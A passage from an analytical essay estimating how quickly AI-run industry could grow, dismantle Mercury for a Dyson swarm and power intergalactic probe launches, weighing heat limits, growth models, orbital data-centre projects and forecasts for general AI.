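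Shubov counts about 50 doublings from a first factory to a civilization with a Dyson swarm, close to the 55 implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. But his factory would need astronauts to run it, on Mercury or in the asteroid belt, and its most complicated parts would come from Earth. He points out that nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself or knows how long it would take to develop one.

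Armstrong and Sandberg's model also assumes that the equipment on the ground always keeps up with the power supply. By the formula above, about 63% of Mercury's mass leaves in the final year, at an average of 6.5 trillion tonnes per second, or 88 kilograms per second from every square metre of the original surface. The ground under the machines would sink by more than 1.5 centimetres each second. A shorter lag would make removal at the end even faster.

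### Heat

Lifting Mercury's material in four years would take an average of about 1.9 × 10^8 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. The machines would turn some of this power into waste heat where they stand. If the waste heat were only a tenth of the lifting power, the surface would have to reach about 4,300 K to radiate it away, while rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K.

Leitl (1999) raised this objection on the same mailing list, in *SPACE*, noting that Mercury's surface is already hot for machines and that a little more radiation would make it intolerable. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling the planet's core but set no limit on the surface temperature.

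*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an online essay, works out the limit in more detail. The Sun's entire output would heat Mercury's surface to about 97,000 K, but the planet would receive much less than that because, given the lag, fewer than 1% of the collectors are working when the last rock leaves. Even that share of the swarm's power would heat the surface above 20,000 K if all of it became heat.

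The essay then estimates how long the job would take if the surface had to stay cool enough for the equipment to survive. The most heat-resistant material it cites, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 K. The essay assumes that the waste heat equals the lifting energy and concludes that the work would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years. The table repeats the calculation for three amounts of waste heat.

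| Highest surface temperature | Waste heat a tenth of lifting energy | Waste heat equal to lifting energy | Waste heat nine times lifting energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 1,300 years | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 84 years | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 17 years | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 5 years | 52 years | 470 years |

The last column applies if all the energy that Armstrong and Sandberg set aside for processing and losses became heat on Mercury. They imagine a factory in orbit doing much of the processing, which would keep that part of the heat off the planet. But the table treats Mercury's surface area as constant, and allowing for the planet's shrinking makes every time in the table two thirds longer.

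In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) replied to Leitl that the heat could go into the planet, the departing rock and large radiators. The planet would absorb it slowly, because by the essay's figures heat spreads only about 25 metres into rock in ten years. The machines would therefore melt the ground beneath them long before they warmed the interior.

The departing rock is a more promising way to remove waste heat. Rock that leaves 1,500 K hotter than it started carries away about 0.75 megajoules per kilogram. Lifting the rock takes 9 megajoules per kilogram at first and an average of 5.5 over the whole job, so the rock could remove waste heat equal to 8% to 14% of the lifting energy. That would be enough for the first column of the table but not the others. Bradbury expected receivers tuned to a single colour of laser light to convert 70% to 90% of the beam into electricity. Even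 at 90%, their losses would equal 11% of the useful power, and the launchers would add more.

Radiators could handle more waste heat. At 2,000 K, they would need about 210 times Mercury's surface area to shed waste heat equal to the lifting energy in four years. Bradbury proposed mounting them on diamond-like stalks that grow from the ground and carry cooling fluid. At one kilogram per square metre, the panels would use a negligible share of the planet's mass, but something would have to hold them up and pump coolant through them while the planet shrank below. His last resort was to vaporize the planet and let the gas condense on thin surfaces farther out, though he suspected this would waste energy and take longer.

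In another of the essay's suggestions, machines throw rock only a few hundred metres up, and a heavy metal scoop in orbit catches it on a low pass. About half the energy would be lost as heat, but the scoop could radiate that heat into space. Nobody has worked out whether a scoop could survive the collisions. The heat limit therefore doesn't rule out dismantling Mercury in a few decades, but the 31-year figure depends on a cooling system that nobody has designed.

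### Using less material, or material from elsewhere

The easiest way around the heat limit may be to dismantle only a small part of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg got their figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre by dividing half the planet's mass by the area of a sphere the size of its orbit. That would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, which they call "ample". They expect the actual structure to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. Shubov cites solar modules already on sale in 2017 with a mass of 350 grams per square metre, less than a tenth of Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, although they cost $25,000 per square metre.

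If collectors weighing about 39 grams per square metre worked, a full swarm would need only 1% of Mercury's mass. Removing the outermost 1% takes about 1.7% of the planet's binding energy. If the waste heat equalled the lifting energy and the surface stayed at 2,000 K, radiating that heat away would take about 14 years, compared with 840 years for dismantling the whole planet.

The asteroid belt could supply a similar amount of material. Shubov puts its mass at 3 × 10^21 kilograms, a little under 1% of Mercury's. Asteroids have weak gravity, and because they are small and scattered, they can shed heat much more easily than a planet. Bradbury considered them but preferred Mercury, because sunlight in the belt is much weaker and exponential growth benefits from plenty of energy at the start. If collectors of Armstrong and Sandberg's design stayed in the belt, at 2.7 times the Earth's distance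 from the Sun, their energy payback time would rise from 2.7 days to about four months, even if lifting material took no energy. With a five-year lag, the power supply would double every 20 months. Moving the collectors closer to the Sun would restore their output, but the trip would lengthen the lag. Bradbury and the essay both suggest starting on Mercury, then using its power to mine the asteroids once the planet gets too hot.

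Collectors could also orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury does. At half Mercury's distance, each square metre receives four times as much light, so a complete swarm needs a quarter of the area. By the formula above, removing the material would then take about 26 years instead of 34, if the lag stays at five years. The collectors would run hotter, and moving them inward would take extra energy or time. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) predicts that real swarms would give off their waste heat in the mid- or near-infrared, or even as visible light, which implies that they would be hot.

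Smith prefers Mars because spacecraft can reach it easily and electronics already work there. He acknowledges that collectors there would need more area to gather the same energy, 23 times as much by his estimate. But his table gives Mars's distance from the Sun as 1.88 times the Earth's, which is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The correct distance is about 1.52 times the Earth's, so the collectors would need about 15 times the area.

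JordanStone estimates that a determined actor could build a full swarm from asteroids in between 20 and 60 years, a range he calls a subjective opinion. It comes from a model that reproduces Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation and then varies the source of material, the distance from the Sun, the refining requirements and the time needed to turn material into collectors. The model is unpublished, so nobody else can check the range. He suspects that robots could turn asteroid material into collectors within days or weeks. At that speed, Armstrong and Sandberg's inputs would give a swarm in under four years, so his 20-year minimum must rest on other delays. He mentions infrastructure, refining, and shortages of rare materials for computers or of argon for thrusters as possible delays, but has published no figures for them.

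### How little of a swarm a launch needs

Launching cheaply at one galaxy with the fission probes described earlier would take about 6 × 10^15 watts, or about one part in 20 billion of what a complete swarm would deliver. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, making enough collectors to supply that power would take about 16 billion tonnes of raw material, even with the heavy half-millimetre design. That is the mass of a rocky asteroid just over two kilometres across.

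By the same formula as before, the supply would reach this level after about 15 years with a five-year lag, 4 years with a one-year lag and 17 months with a three-month lag. Each is less than 40% of the time to a complete swarm. Launching cheaply at all 116 million galaxies in range of a fission probe takes about 0.6% of a swarm, which the actor would have much later, after about 34 of the 39 years to a complete swarm with a five-year lag. An actor willing to use its entire supply could power the whole fission fleet in three weeks with 0.1% of a swarm, and the larger fusion fleet in about eight months. JordanStone similarly says that an actor with 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to finishing it.

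Heat doesn't matter much for a single cheap launch. Mercury receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, nearly 30 times the power required. (*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* gives 6.5 × 10^15 watts, but its own figures for the sunlight and the planet's size multiply to the higher number.) An actor could do without a swarm, since panels covering all of Mercury and turning a third of the light into useful power would supply about nine actors. The limits on heat and mass that could stretch construction of a full swarm to centuries would therefore barely delay broad access.

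Smith proposes a much smaller swarm of about 5.5 billion satellites around Mars, made on the planet's surface and launched by electromagnetic accelerators. Construction could start by 2040, and the swarm's output would match the world's 2019 power consumption, 18.35 terawatts, within 50 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines would pass that level in about a decade. Smith's swarm would be too small for a cheap launch, but three and a half years of its entire output would be enough energy for the two fission probes that Armstrong and Sandberg would send to a galaxy.

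A small swarm is also easier to run. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on collectors that nobody steers. They typically collide after roughly their orbital period divided by the share of the sky around the star that they cover. At Mercury's distance, that is about 88 days for a complete swarm, 240 years for a thousandth of one, and five billion years for the two million square kilometres of collectors that a single cheap launch needs. Armstrong and Sandberg consider collisions manageable because the collectors could correct their own orbits, but a nearly complete swarm would need that steering to work all the time.

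Finishing a swarm would also endanger the Earth, because collectors surrounding the Sun inside the Earth's orbit would block the planet's sunlight and give off heat instead. Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse* reports a study by the physicist Ian Marius Peters, who found that a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could limit the warming to about 3 K. At that distance, collectors need 30 times the area they would at Mercury's orbit to catch the same light. Peters's swarm would use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, which is more than Mercury would contain even if the whole planet were about 29% silicon, like its crust.

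## How fast AI-run research and industry could get there

The Mercury calculation begins with a working mine on Mercury. Before that, someone has to invent the machines and build an industry that can make them. Several researchers have estimated how fast such an industry could grow, but almost nobody has estimated how long inventing the machines would take.

### An economy that builds its own workers

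Today a new factory is little use without people to staff it. If robots could do the work, factories could make robots as well as machines, and growth would depend on how fast the equipment could reproduce itself. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates this rate in a 2026 series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. He also uses data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out.

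If nobody consumes anything, all output goes into making other goods, replacing worn-out equipment or adding new equipment:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the goods the industry uses up, D the replacements it needs, and K the equipment it has to own. Binder uses a method von Neumann developed to look for the mix of industries that allows the highest g.

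Suppose an economy has only one industry, in which $1 million of equipment produces $1 million of goods a year. If production uses up $400,000 of those goods and replacing worn-out equipment takes another $100,000, the remaining $500,000 becomes additional equipment, so the growth rate g is 0.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g, or 1.4 years.

Using the 2017 US tables and assuming free labour, Binder gets between 0.61 and 1.38 a year, depending on how many hours the factories run. He then adds costs and delays one at a time to get the doubling times in this table.

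| Each row adds one assumption | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 14 months | 9 months |
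| People consume part of the output | 3 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Robots make little difference in the second row because Binder (2026) expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces workers paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't change the growth rate significantly. But in his own series, for factories that run day and night, the tenfold rise cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

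The rates in the table also assume that the economy already has the best mix of industries for growth, but the US economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how quickly the mix could change. If people reinvest half of all output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing.

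Robots would be scarce at first. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that production would take time to catch up even if the robots' abilities jumped overnight. Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

All these figures assume today's production methods, which companies chose because wages are high. Cheap robot labour would favour older methods that use more workers and less machinery. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets each industry choose among US methods from 1947 to 2017, and separately estimates the savings from cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. He concludes that the economy could double every four to eight months using only methods that people have already used somewhere.

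### Why energy limits growth

Fossil fuels couldn't support this growth for long. Binder estimates that building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate.

He therefore compares two automated economies. In both, factories run day and night, nobody needs offices, and there are no construction delays. With today's mix of energy sources, the highest growth rate is 1.15 a year, which doubles the economy in seven months. If all the energy comes from today's solar panels, the rate falls to 0.48 a year and doubling takes 1.4 years.

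Solar power slows growth because a solar electricity industry takes about 1.6 years to produce as much as went into building it, counting everything its suppliers need. Machine tools and steel take less than a month. An industry's yearly growth rate can't exceed one divided by the number of years this takes, so solar power alone limits the whole economy's growth rate to 0.64 a year.

As Epoch AI reports, Binder then designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could build much faster. If the number of panels doubles every few months, new ones soon far outnumber the old, so it is no advantage that present panels can last 25 years. Binder's panel is a plastic film that lasts one year and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Machines would unroll the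 film and staple it to the ground. Batteries that work by rusting and restoring iron would supply power at night, and aluminium cables would carry power up to 1,000 kilometres.

This system returns the energy spent on it in 10.4 days. If the factories that make it took no energy to build, the supply could double in about a week. To include the factories, Binder solves an equation that comes to

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

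where g is now the growth rate per day. The term with 154 is the energy needed to build the factories. It increases with g because in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have had little time to earn back their own energy. The solution is 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. Processing and construction delays raise this to 16 days. Without those delays but with factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be about a month.

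Sixteen days is only a lower limit for the economy's doubling time, because other industries may be slower. When Binder assumes free energy but leaves all other production unchanged, growth rises only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, and the economy still takes five and a half months to double because machine tools and steel hold it back. He thinks mining and smelting could keep pace with energy, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need longer supply chains.

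The design also needs parts that nobody can yet supply on this scale. Double-layer perovskite panels are not in mass production. Researchers have shown the battery's catalyst lasts for hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at about five times the world's present energy use, although seawater contains more iodine and other panels might not need caesium. Binder also relied on an AI model, Claude, to estimate the size of the factories and how long they take to build. His calculation assumes decades of engineering advances, so anyone using the 16-day figure has to add the time those advances would take.

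### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through phones that watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They reason that the best workers are up to twice as productive as the average, the best firms are about three times as productive, and office workers who lose their jobs could double the number of manual workers.

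Multiplying these gaps is valid only if they are independent, but a top firm may do well partly because it hires the best workers. Binder uses a narrower measure, output per unit of input, and finds the best factories beat the average by about 50%. He thinks AI could close only a third of that gap, since location, pricing and measurement errors explain much of the rest.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, although an appendix also gives "a few years". The most recent doubling took six years. They base the estimate on two calculations. First, US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so at that rate it would take about two years to reproduce them. (The note prints "billions" by mistake.) Better management by AI could shorten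 this. Second, a $100,000 humanoid robot could do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months, but having to build new factories raises this to about a year.

These results agree well with Binder's but aren't fully independent of them. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first calculation, and both sets of results rely on US data about production with human workers, so an error in applying that data to robots would affect both.

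The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar argue from biology that these machines might eventually double their numbers as fast as some animals can. Fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. In their essay for Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho accept that such animals prove fast doubling is physically possible, but they call this weak evidence about AI. A rat colony also has an easier task than an industry, because other organisms make its food.

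Smaller machines may speed up growth well before nanotechnology is available. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a machine shop that copies itself could double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of its usual size, because many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. Most of the shops would make more small shops, while a few would make full-sized goods.

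### Forty-four doublings

The Sun gives off roughly 19 trillion times the 2 × 10^13 watts that the world now uses, so the world's energy use would have to double 44 times to match it. The Mercury model needs about 55 doublings because it starts with one square kilometre of panels instead of the whole world's energy supply. A cheap launch to one galaxy takes only about 350 times the world's present energy use, or between eight and nine doublings.

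| Growth assumption | Doubling time | Time to the energy for one cheap launch | Time to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods, all solar | 1.4 years | 12 years | 64 years |
| Present methods, present energy mix | 7 months | 5 years | 27 years |
| Present methods, free energy | 5.5 months | 4 years | 20 years |
| Minimal solar system, with everything else keeping pace | 16 days | 4 to 5 months | 2 years |

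These times assume that a single actor starts with all the energy the world uses today and reinvests everything. An actor with a tenth of that energy would need three or four more doublings. The second row also assumes that fossil fuels last, which they wouldn't.

Growth might speed up along the way. Forethought estimates from the falling costs of other products that robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time never falls below six weeks, which is the doubling time of a rat population, 44 doublings take about nine years when the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. They take six and a half years if it doubles after every doubling, and twelve if it doubles after every five. Forethought's estimate comes largely from chemicals, computer hardware and energy technology, and no product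 has ever kept to such a trend for 44 doublings.

The Earth is also too small for most of this growth. Binder calculates that covering all its land with his panels would supply 6 × 10^15 watts. That is about eight doublings from today, and almost exactly what one actor needs for a cheap launch to one galaxy. The other 36 doublings would have to happen in space.

### Why the rates may not hold in space

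Collectors in orbit around the Sun don't need batteries for the night or protection from rain, and near Mercury they receive almost seven times as much sunlight as near the Earth. Their payback time could therefore be even shorter than on Earth, and in the Mercury model it is 2.7 days.

But Binder's design depends on the Earth. Its plastic film comes from oil, gas or coal, and its batteries take oxygen from the air. Builders on Mercury or an asteroid would need a different panel, and different factories to make it. The input-output tables include about 400 industries that all sell to one another, and a colony would have to bring each of them along, replace it with something simpler or keep importing its products. Binder's model doesn't show which of these options would work. A sceptical reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says present research on space industry is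 as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a gigafactory.

Distance adds further delays. Binder finds that energy on Earth could still double in a month or less if materials took 12 days to travel between steps, but a trip between planets takes months or years. The third part of his series uses the same delay formula as for Mercury, r = k × exp(−rL), where r is the growth rate, k is the growth rate without delays and L is the lag. His minimal solar system has a growth rate of about 16 a year without delays. A lag of one year would raise its doubling time from 16 days to 4 months, and 44 doublings would take 15 years instead of two. With that lag, panels that produced the energy used to make them in half the time would cut the doubling time only from 4 months to 3.3.

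The delay would matter less if each colony made everything it needed from nearby material. A self-replicating probe has to do this anyway, so the fastest-growing industry in space may resemble such a probe. Whether that industry can grow fast therefore depends on an invention we can't forecast from economic data.

### How long the inventing would take

If AI brings a century of progress within a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, research will move at ten times its usual speed. In their paper's abstract, they suggest the same progress could even come "over just a few years". To estimate when probes could launch, we would also need to know how many years of ordinary progress they require.

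*The future will be weirder than that*, a forum post, guesses that people could develop self-replicating probes within another 500 years, and that superhuman AI working 100 times faster could do it in "five years or so". At ten times the speed, it would take 50 years. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the necessary technology within a few millennia. If that means 3,000 years of progress at human speed, it would take 300 years at ten times the speed or 30 years at 100 times.

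Cotra's estimate for near-light-speed spacecraft is much shorter, at a year or two. If the work would take people 500 years, AI would have to average between 250 and 500 times the human pace. That might be possible if each generation of AI develops a more powerful one, as Cotra expects. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, much depends on whether twice the research effort makes AI algorithms at least twice as good. Even if it does, better algorithms would provide more and better researchers, but not the factories and tests that a spacecraft also needs.

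In their July 2026 reply, Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that, as Cotra claims, AI would improve very quickly once it could do all AI research. They are less sure of Cotra's further claim that enough excellent AI researchers could then build near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years, because almost nobody has studied how hard such spacecraft are to develop. They also warn against using economic growth as a measure of expansion into space. Even if AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we couldn't infer from that whether anyone had spread to the stars.

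Denain and Ho argue that even if nobody can predict what a superhuman AI would do, researchers can start with a weaker case. They could imagine a billion AI workers who each match the best human experts, then ask how long those workers would take. If the workers could finish within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, researchers could debate which further abilities would make the difference. This method could show that a short development time is possible, but it couldn't prove that a long one is necessary, since a smarter AI might find an easier design.

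Experiments may limit the speed more than thinking does. Suppose a tenth of the 500 years consists of tests that nobody can speed up. Even if AI does everything else 100 times faster, development still takes about 55 years. Testing whether a factory can copy itself takes at least as long as making one copy, and finding errors that build up over generations takes several copies. Tests on Mercury also require travel there. Forethought notes that some fields may not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because they need more physical equipment for experiments.

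AI could speed up testing by running many tests at once, replacing some with simulations, building test factories in vacuum chambers on Earth and choosing designs that are easy to test. An actor in a hurry might skip the last tests and launch several designs, hoping that one works. Testing would then delay the first launch less than it delays a reliable probe.

### What could slow it down

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that these forecasts assume AI will never do all human work, which is an assumption about technology rather than economics. Transformative AI can, by definition, do most human work, so the relevant critics here are those who think growth would stay slow even then.

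Some argue that tasks only people can do would limit growth. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. If it didn't, the economy could stall after little more than four doublings, and a cheap launch takes more than eight. For output to grow that much, about 350-fold, people could be needed for at most one task in 350.

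Chips could hold growth back in a similar way. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thinks that making the most advanced chips might be too complex for production to double every year, however much people spend. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for longer lead times by increasing production. The reader doubts that money can make up for long lead times, and suggests the problem might appear only at the fourth doubling. Another reader suggests using older chips, which are easier to make. Binder admits that he hasn't studied the question in detail and that his tables could hide such a shortage inside a larger industry.

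The usual reply to arguments about bottlenecks is that people find substitutes. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes how this may have happened in the Industrial Revolution. Farmland rents hardly rose after 1750, even though growing population and wages should have made land scarcer and sent rents soaring. This was probably because coal and steam power took over work that had depended on land. The economy escaped a limit that had lasted for centuries, but only because coal was available.

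The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites economists who found that research productivity is "falling sharply", so each new advance takes more work than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth can still accelerate if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. As Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains, a larger economy can pay for more research, which makes all its other inputs more productive. Once AI does the work, the number of workers also grows with the economy, so each round of growth can be faster than the one before. But the review calls this strong evidence, not proof, because other bottlenecks may be shaping growth today.

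Binder's simpler answer is that his economy grows without any new ideas. That works for factories and solar panels, which already exist, but not for replicators or relativistic launchers, which have yet to be invented. Falling research productivity could therefore delay probes even while industry doubles every year.

Government regulation could also delay robots, but Binder doesn't expect it to stop them, because any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours, and "someone would say yes". He also thinks a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But those years matter a great deal for the length of the window, because each year of delay after transformative AI arrives gives people another year to agree on rules.

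The last objection is that people may not want so much. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy doubled every month. Others answer that arms races and ideological projects have no natural limit, but the reader sees these as special cases. Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow if its owners wanted it to, which doesn't settle whether they would. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the same criticism, writing that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

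Weak demand for energy would delay some launches more than others. For a launch to be cheap, the actor needs a use for the other 99 percent of its energy, which is hundreds of times what the whole world uses now. Without arms races or something similar, that demand might take a long time to appear. But an actor that cared only about launching wouldn't need customers, and could stop expanding as soon as it had enough energy for its probes.

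## What exists today, and what forecasters expect

Companies have begun to put computers in orbit, where solar panels can generate power almost continuously. JordanStone sees these projects as the start of a competition for the Sun's energy. People still build every satellite in factories on Earth, whereas the swarm calculations rely on machines that turn local rock into more machines.

### Data centres in orbit

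On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to one million solar-powered satellites that would run AI programs. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* calculates that the complete network would give its computers an average of 175 gigawatts, or 175 kilowatts per satellite. All the data centres on Earth drew about 55 gigawatts in 2025.

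Even so, a cheap launch to one galaxy would need 34,000 times as much power as Starmind. Armstrong and Sandberg would send two fission probes to each galaxy. If SpaceX switched off every computer in Starmind and stored the energy instead, it would take about 350 years to save enough for both probes. A complete Dyson swarm would deliver about 700 trillion times as much power as Starmind.

The approval also doesn't show that SpaceX can build the network. It covers only certain radio links, and SpaceX must submit more documents before it can place satellites above 600 kilometres, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists the deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and one million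 by 2040.

If SpaceX only just met the 2035 and 2040 deadlines, its network would double about every 18 months between them. That is close to Binder's doubling time of 1.4 years for an automated economy that runs on today's solar panels. But Starmind can grow only as fast as people make and launch satellites, whereas the factories in Binder's economy build more factories.

The hardware already in orbit is tiny by comparison. Starcloud, a startup, launched a 60-kilogram satellite in November 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2025) compares the satellite to a small refrigerator. The satellite has 2,000 times the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's model replicator but can't make anything.

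Google launched the first test satellite of its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. According to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*, the company has made contact with the satellite but doesn't yet know how well its chips will perform in orbit. Google is pursuing the project partly for the sunlight. Beals (2025) writes in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth.

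Before the test, Google had concluded that neither basic physics nor cost rules out orbital data centres. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) lists cooling, communication with the ground and reliability among the remaining problems. A satellite has to radiate all its heat because it has no air or water to carry it away. Cooling is also the main obstacle to dismantling Mercury quickly.

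Even for this much smaller project, the heads of SpaceX and Google disagree about dates, and both companies would benefit if investors believed their forecasts. SpaceX's Elon Musk said in 2026 that space would become the cheapest place to train AI within two or three years. Google's Sundar Pichai told Fox News that orbital data centres would seem more normal in "a decade or so" (Quartz, 2026).

### Getting material into space

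SpaceX plans to launch Starmind on Starship, its large reusable rocket. Starship put 26 communication satellites into orbit on each of its test flights of 28 September and 13 November 2026. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that Starship can carry at most 60 satellites of this type, and that each should last about five years. People have launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957.

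If 60 Starmind satellites also fitted on a flight, a million would need almost 17,000 flights. If they too lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch about nine rockets every day just to replace worn-out satellites. SpaceX doesn't yet reuse Starship routinely. It has caught a returning Starship at its launch pad, but the rocket's booster had exploded the day before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

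Nine flights a day from Earth would still be far too few to build the energy supply for one cheap launch. Suppose each flight could deliver 100 tonnes of finished collectors to Mercury's distance from the Sun. With Armstrong and Sandberg's half-millimetre collectors, the supply would take 78 million flights, or about 24,000 years. Collectors a hundred times lighter would cut this to 780,000 flights and 240 years. An actor with very light collectors and a much larger fleet of rockets could therefore build the supply without mining in space, but it would take decades.

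Cost matters as much as the number of flights. At $100 per kilogram, launching the heavier collectors would cost about $780 trillion, several times the world's yearly output, and launching the lighter ones about $8 trillion. Google's case for Suncatcher also depends on cheap launches. SiliconANGLE's *Google to launch satellites equipped with its TPU AI chips in 2027* (2025) quotes Beals as saying that launching and running a data centre in space could eventually cost about as much as powering one on the ground.

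Mining in space would avoid most of this cost, but it has hardly begun. JordanStone mentions two asteroid-mining companies, Karman+ and AstroForge, that have each raised tens of millions of dollars. The probes Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx have brought asteroid samples back to Earth, the larger weighing about 120 grams. Building the collectors for one cheap launch would take about 16 billion tonnes of rock.

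Nobody has built a mass driver on the Moon either. A mass driver is an electromagnetic track that would throw material into space without a rocket. It would have to accelerate the material to about 2.4 kilometres per second, a speed existing railguns can reach on Earth. Probes launched at half the speed of light would need to reach about 60,000 times that speed.

Laser sails are the main alternative to such a launcher. Olson's *Capturing the cosmos* describes Breakthrough Starshot and NASA's Project Starlight as in active development, but JordanStone writes about Starshot's lasers as a past plan. Starshot's designers planned a craft of a few grams that would fly past a nearby star without stopping. Even if it worked, someone would still have to invent the replicator and a way to slow the craft down.

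### Machines that copy themselves

No machine can yet build a complete copy of itself from raw material. Some 3D printers, such as the open-source RepRap, print many of their own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. Shubov noted that factories can't fully copy themselves yet either.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at a Canadian centre for self-replication research, is much more optimistic. He titled a 2022 paper *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he considers what an alien probe could build here in order to work out what traces such probes might have left near us. He thinks the Moon would be the best base for manufacturing, and that a probe could make a nuclear reactor there from local material. His example is the Magnox, an early British design that runs on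 natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant.

Ellery expects people to develop self-replication soon, possibly before interstellar engines, which he says should become practical within half a century. He also cites an estimate that a civilization needs a few hundred to a few thousand years to get from radio to interstellar flight, but objects that the estimate ignores exponential progress in technology.

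A design for a lunar reactor doesn't show that machines could mine the uranium, refine it and make every pump and valve. Ellery knows the field well, but he has built his career on it and may be too hopeful. His prediction of "imminent" can't be checked because it gives no year. A machine that copies itself on the Moon would also still be far from a probe that can brake at another galaxy.

### When the window might open

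The window opens when AI can do most research and most physical work, but few forecasts cover exactly that milestone. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that the usual terms are too vague to forecast. For instance, "transformative AI" originally meant AI that causes a change as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. People might not agree that it had arrived until that change was well under way.

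The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of this vagueness by setting tests. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass a simple conversation test, do well at language and mathematics problems, and learn an old video game. In late October 2026, the median forecast for this was September 2027. To count as "general", a system must also pass a much harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write code and assemble a model car with a robot. The median forecast for this was November 2030, with a 50% chance of it happening between March 2028 and October 2036.

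About 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI, one of the larger samples on the subject. A robot that can assemble a model car may still be unable to run a mine, so the period between transformative AI and cheap launches to other galaxies could begin years after a system passes the tests used in the forecast.

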